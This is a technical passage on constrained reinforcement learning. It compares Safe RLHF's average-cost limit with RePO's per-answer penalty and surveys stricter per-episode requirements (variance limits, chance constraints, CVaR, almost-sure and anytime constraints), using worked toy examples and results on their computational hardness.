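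One experiment started with a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit made it no safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. The table shows the paper's main comparison, on two small language models. The cost model and GPT-4 assessed answers to different sets of prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

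| Model | Training | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost (limit 0) | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | basic fine-tuning | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
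| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B easily meets the average limit, yet 23% of its answers are unsafe according to the same cost model. The Alpaca results are a better test of compensation because Safe RLHF and RePO reach similar average costs, but RePO reduces the share of unsafe answers from 9.4% to 3.9%. For Llama, RePO also greatly lowers the average cost, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from preventing compensation.

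People who receive unsafe answers, or suffer from what others do with them, gain nothing from an exceptionally cautious reply to someone else. More answers make the average more reliable but do not help these people. If 3.9% of answers are unsafe, a million similar prompts produce about 39,000 unsafe answers. Removing randomness would not help either, since the model in the two-prompt example could give the same answers every time.

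The average also depends on which prompts people send. In the example, it stays below zero only while the second prompt makes up less than two thirds of the total, and a malicious user can send only that prompt.

Later work has partly moved away from the limit that holds only on average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes it as often inadequate where controlling rare, severe harm is crucial. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still presents it as the Safe RLHF formulation, but lists several methods that replace it with stricter requirements.

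*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends applying the limit to the average cost. Its penalty also replaces negative values with zero, but only after averaging, so the model with costs of −10 and 5 would incur no penalty. The paper argues that enforcing safety for every answer would require a worst-case limit over all possible responses, which would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization".

Peng and colleagues agree that a model with no unsafe answers is extremely hard to find, and perhaps impossible. RePO avoids the worst-case problem by penalising only the unsafe answers that come up in training, and some unsafe answers remain. Its results do not refute the warning about worst-case limits, but they show that training can stop safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones without enforcing such a limit. In these two models, it did so without reducing measured helpfulness.

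## What can be required of each episode instead, and what does it cost?

A car with a 50-litre tank needs a limit on fuel that holds on every trip. Several requirements lie between that and a limit on average fuel use. In the table, C is the total cost of one episode, such as a mission's flying time, Cₜ is the cost up to step t, and d is the limit. For an objective whose return must reach a minimum level, C is the negative of the return.

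| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every policy the agent may draw is acceptable | E[C given the policy] ≤ d for each of them |
| Limited variance | E[C] ≤ d and Var(C) ≤ v |
| Limited chance of violation | P(C > d) ≤ δ |
| Limited average over the worst share α of episodes | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d |
| No violation in any episode | P(C ≤ d) = 1 |
| No violation at any moment | P(Cₜ ≤ d for every t) = 1 |

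If α = δ, each of the last three requirements implies the one above it. The first two do not fit neatly into this order. A variance limit, for example, can be looser or stricter than the others, depending on v.

### Drawing only acceptable policies

If every plan the trader uses must succeed at least 88% of the time, DI is still the best choice. It takes 3.3 units (29%) longer than the best mixture of TI and II.

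The trader can recover part of the loss by drawing a route at random later in the trip. Suppose the chance of success only has to be 88% at launch. The trader can fly out directly and, on reaching the second planet, return by the indirect route with probability 0.852 and teleport otherwise. This meets the requirement and takes 13.2 units on average. But a trader who draws teleportation then knows that the journey home is only 85% safe.

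Finding the best acceptable fixed policy requires the same difficult search for deterministic policies. McMahan's method makes this search manageable if there is only one constraint.

### Limiting the variance

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, propose maximising the utility of expected returns subject to a limit on how much returns vary between episodes. Their example is a fishing company that needs a good average catch for its cash flow, but very large catches cause storage problems and very small ones disappoint customers.

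A standard test problem, in which a submarine trades time against treasure, illustrates the drawback. Alternating between a 1-step trip for a treasure of 1 and a 19-step trip for 124 averages 62.5 treasure and 10 steps per trip. Alternating between a 5-step trip for 3 and a 14-step trip for 50 averages 26.5 treasure and 9.5 steps. The difference in treasure between the two trips falls from 123 to 47, but the average treasure falls by more than half.

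In Space Traders, the best mixture's flying time has a standard deviation of 6.3 units. Flying DI with probability 0.6 and TI with probability 0.4 also succeeds 88% of the time and reduces the standard deviation to 5.1, with an average flying time of 12.1 units. So DI is useful as a base policy for reducing the variation, even though a mixture of TI and II dominates it on averages.

Variance is a crude measure of risk because it penalises unusually short missions as much as unusually long ones. DI takes 16 units of time when it succeeds and 1 unit when pirates end the mission, so all its variance comes from missions that end early. If the pirates held the ship until 16 units had passed, the variance would fall to zero, but the trader would be no better off.

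A mixture can also exceed a variance limit that all its base policies meet, because its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. In the three-action problem, always taking a₁ and always taking a₂ each give zero variance, but an even mixture of the two policies has a variance of 225 on each objective.

The variance depends on the expected square of the total cost, which the occupancy measure does not determine. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) proved that maximising the average reward under a variance limit is NP-hard, even when episodes have a fixed number of steps.

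### Less randomness is not always more reliability

Vamplew and colleagues treat the search for the best deterministic policy as a special case of limiting variation. But a deterministic policy removes only the agent's own randomness, as another of their examples shows. An agent first receives (1, 0) or (3, 0) with equal probability and then chooses one of five actions, A to E. Its goal is to maximise the second objective while getting at least 4.4 on the first. Every action reaches 4.4 after (3, 0), but only E does after (1, 0).

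| Policy | Expected return | Episodes that reach 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A or D by coin toss | (4.4, 7.5) | half |
| Always choose C | (4.5, 6) | half |
| Choose E after (1, 0) and A after (3, 0) | (4.6, 5) | all |

Always choosing C gives the same amount of the second objective in every episode, but it misses the threshold exactly as often as the coin toss. To reach the threshold in every episode, the agent has to respond to its first reward, and it gives up a third of the second objective compared with the coin toss.

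### Limiting the chance of violation

A limit on the probability of a violation is called a chance constraint. This probability is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 in episodes with a violation and 0 in the others. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses this to turn a chance constraint into an ordinary constraint on an expected value, after adding the relevant history to the state.

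The trader's 88% requirement is already a chance constraint, because a mission either succeeds or fails. Like any average guarantee, it may no longer hold once the trader has drawn a plan at random.

The requirement becomes stricter if it covers both objectives together. Suppose 88% of missions must succeed within 16 units of time. II takes 22 units, so it no longer helps. Only DI succeeds within 16 units often enough on its own, and the best policy is the earlier mixture of 60% DI and 40% TI. The deadline adds 0.9 units of time compared with the original mixture.

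Many safety problems require a robot to stay out of unsafe states for a whole episode with at least a stated probability. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a common substitute, limiting the expected number of steps in unsafe states. This works because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. But it can be far too strict. If a robot that enters an unsafe area always stays there for 50 steps, limiting the expected number to 0.01 lets it enter in only one episode in 5,000, although the aim was one in 100.

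Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the substitute by estimating the probability of a violation directly from complete episodes. They prove that, with high probability, any violation during training stays below a bound that depends on the estimation error. By their formula, estimating the probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes at least 120,000 episodes before each policy update. They used the method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that these experiments did not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

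### Limiting the worst cases

A chance constraint does not limit how bad the violations are. Under the best mixture of TI and II, 20% of missions take more than 16 units, which satisfies a 20% limit on such missions. The mixture would still satisfy that limit if II took 2,200 units instead of 22.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share α of episodes. For α = 0.2, the mixture of TI and II has a CVaR of 22 units, and the mixture of DI and TI has a CVaR of 16. A general formula is

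CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over z of z + E[max(0, C − z)]/α.

The formula also provides a way to compute a policy. For a fixed z, the agent only has to minimise the expected amount by which its cost exceeds z. To do this, it subtracts each cost from z and includes the remainder in the state. The planner then searches for the best z. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) uses this kind of enlarged state to learn policies under a CVaR limit.

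Mixing two acceptable policies can break a CVaR limit. Suppose a tenth of one policy's episodes have a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of zero, while every episode of another policy has a cost of 50. For α = 0.2, each policy has a CVaR of 50, so both meet a limit of 50. In an even mixture, the worst fifth of episodes consists of the 5% of all episodes with a cost of 100 and another 15% with a cost of 50, so the CVaR is 62.5. Mixing acceptable policies cannot break a limit on the average cost or a chance constraint.

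The computation needed to handle a CVaR limit depends on the problem. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) studies the probability of reaching a target and long-run averages. With one objective, a CVaR limit makes these problems no harder, but with several objectives they become NP-hard. A CVaR limit can be easier to handle than the weaker chance constraint. For this reason, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) uses CVaR to approximate chance constraints in control problems.

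### Every episode and every moment

When a limit must hold in every episode, the agent usually has to keep track of how much of that limit it has used. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Going left earns a reward but causes one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. If the agent may suffer at most Δ units of damage, it should go left Δ times and then right. A fixed policy, which makes the same choice at every step, is safe only if it goes right immediately, because otherwise it goes left forever. Choosing at random at each step is also unsafe, because the agent could go left more than Δ times.

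Their solution is to add the remaining damage budget to the state. For each action a in each state s, they compute the smallest budget k(s, a) with which the agent can still be sure of staying within the limit:

k(s, a) = the maximum over possible next states s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + the minimum over a′ of k(s′, a′)].

An action is allowed only if the remaining budget is at least k. The probabilities of the next states do not appear in the formula, so a one-in-a-million risk counts as much as an even chance. In Space Traders, a budget of zero failures rules out every plan except II, which raises the average time from 11.2 units to 22. Vamplew and colleagues reach the same conclusion about requiring success in every mission.

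*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies limits on accumulated cost that must hold at every moment. These differ from limits on the final total when costs can be negative. For example, a car that needs 60 litres to reach a pump and then refuels with 30 has a net consumption of 30 litres, but with a 50-litre tank it runs out before it gets there.

McMahan and Zhu prove that randomising gains nothing under such a limit. If a random policy never breaks the limit, every action it might choose is safe, so the agent can always take the best of them. The same argument applies to a limit on the total in every episode, but not to a limit on the average or a chance constraint, where the agent can offset a risky action by sometimes choosing a safer one.

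### Why certainty can be free

In the three-action problem at γ = 0.9, a suitable schedule returns (15, 15) in every episode. No policy has a higher minimum, so requiring a guarantee for every episode does not lower the best achievable minimum.

A user could also limit the imbalance at every step. If the agent always takes the action that helps whichever objective is behind, the two discounted totals never differ by more than 3, and both end at 15. The greedy schedule also ends at (15, 15), but its totals are (14.06, 0) after six steps.

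This works because the agent faces the same choice at every step, whereas the trader chooses an outward route only once per mission.

Repetition helps only if later steps count for enough. At γ = 0.4, the best schedule scores 2 and the even mixture scores 2.5, so requiring certainty lowers the score by a fifth. Wachi and colleagues note that requiring safety with certainty usually lowers the reward. The size of the reduction depends on the problem and on the period the requirement covers.

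The trader can therefore get certainty much more cheaply over many missions. Suppose at least 88 of every 100 missions must succeed, without exception. This gives the trader a budget of 12 failures, so one solution is to fly TI until 12 missions have failed and II from then on. Compared with flying II every time, TI saves 90 units of time for each expected failure. The trader uses about 11.6 of the 12 permitted failures on average, so 100 missions take about

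2,200 − 90 × 11.6 ≈ 1,150 units,

or 11.5 per mission. This is only 0.3 more than the random mixture, which has a 42% chance of falling short of 88 successes. Guaranteeing 88 successes in 100 missions thus costs about 3% more time, while guaranteeing success in every mission nearly doubles the time.

### Long-run averages

With long-run averages, a single run may repeat enough for a guarantee on the average to hold within that run. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (Ross and Varadarajan, 1989) compares a limit on the expected average cost with a sample-path constraint, which requires the average cost in a single run to meet the limit with probability 1. The two are equivalent in some classes of problem, but in many others they lead to different policies.

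The depot and the stay-or-leave problem illustrate the two cases. At the depot, an agent that chooses the quick trip with probability 3/4 each time averages (0.5, 0.5) in almost every run, so it loses nothing by meeting the stricter requirement. In the stay-or-leave problem, suppose the aim is to maximise the second objective while keeping the first at least 0.5. The even mixture achieves this only in expectation, because each run averages (1, 0) or (0, 1). To meet the minimum in every run, the agent must never leave, so it gets none of the second objective.

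The stricter requirement can make the policy simpler. In this problem, no stationary policy comes close to the even mixture, but never leaving is a stationary policy. Ross and Varadarajan proved that a nearly optimal stationary policy exists under a sample-path constraint if some policy meets the constraint and the agent can get from any state to any other. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* removes the second condition. If the limit is on the expected average instead, there may be no nearly optimal stationary policy.

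*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) studies the compromise of maximising the expected average while guaranteeing, with a stated probability, that a run's average reaches certain levels. In the stay-or-leave problem, if 80% of runs must average at least 0.5 on the first objective, the agent can leave in the other 20%. If it does, its expected average is (0.8, 0.2), so each percentage point of runs allowed to miss the threshold adds 0.01 to the second objective.

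### The cost of computation

McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under a cost limit that must hold at every moment is NP-hard, even with a single state and no randomness. In their proof, the agent considers the items of a knapsack problem one at a time, with each item's value as its reward and its weight as its cost. With two such limits, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.

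The problem is easier if costs take only a few values, because the agent can add its accumulated cost to the state. McMahan and Zhu build this larger state space forwards from the start, adding only the totals the agent can reach through actions that are safe at the time. Any standard method can then find the best policy.

McMahan's 2024 method for deterministic policies also works for a single limit that must hold in every episode or at every moment, with the same guarantees. It does not extend to chance constraints, where even finding one acceptable policy is NP-hard.

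Allowing a small violation changes this. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives an algorithm that covers limits on averages, chance constraints and limits that must hold in every episode or at every moment, as well as combinations of these. Its policy earns at least as much as the best policy that satisfies the original constraints, but it may exceed each limit by ε. A chance constraint P(C > d) ≤ δ, for example, becomes

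P(C > d + ε) ≤ δ + ε.

For a fixed range of costs, the running time with H steps, S states, A actions and m constraints grows at most in proportion to H⁶ᵐ⁺¹S⁴ᵐ⁺²A/ε³ᵐ. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by 8 with one constraint and by 64 with two. For chance constraints, S is larger than the original number of states because each state must include the accumulated cost. McMahan also proves that the problem becomes NP-hard again if the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem.

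Going slightly over a budget may be harmless, but a car with a 50-litre tank will stop before finishing a route that needs 50.1 litres. Setting the limit slightly below 50 could allow for the error, but McMahan and Zhu show that even a tiny change in the limit can greatly reduce the best achievable reward. For example, if the only worthwhile route needs exactly 50 litres, a limit of 49.9 rules it out.
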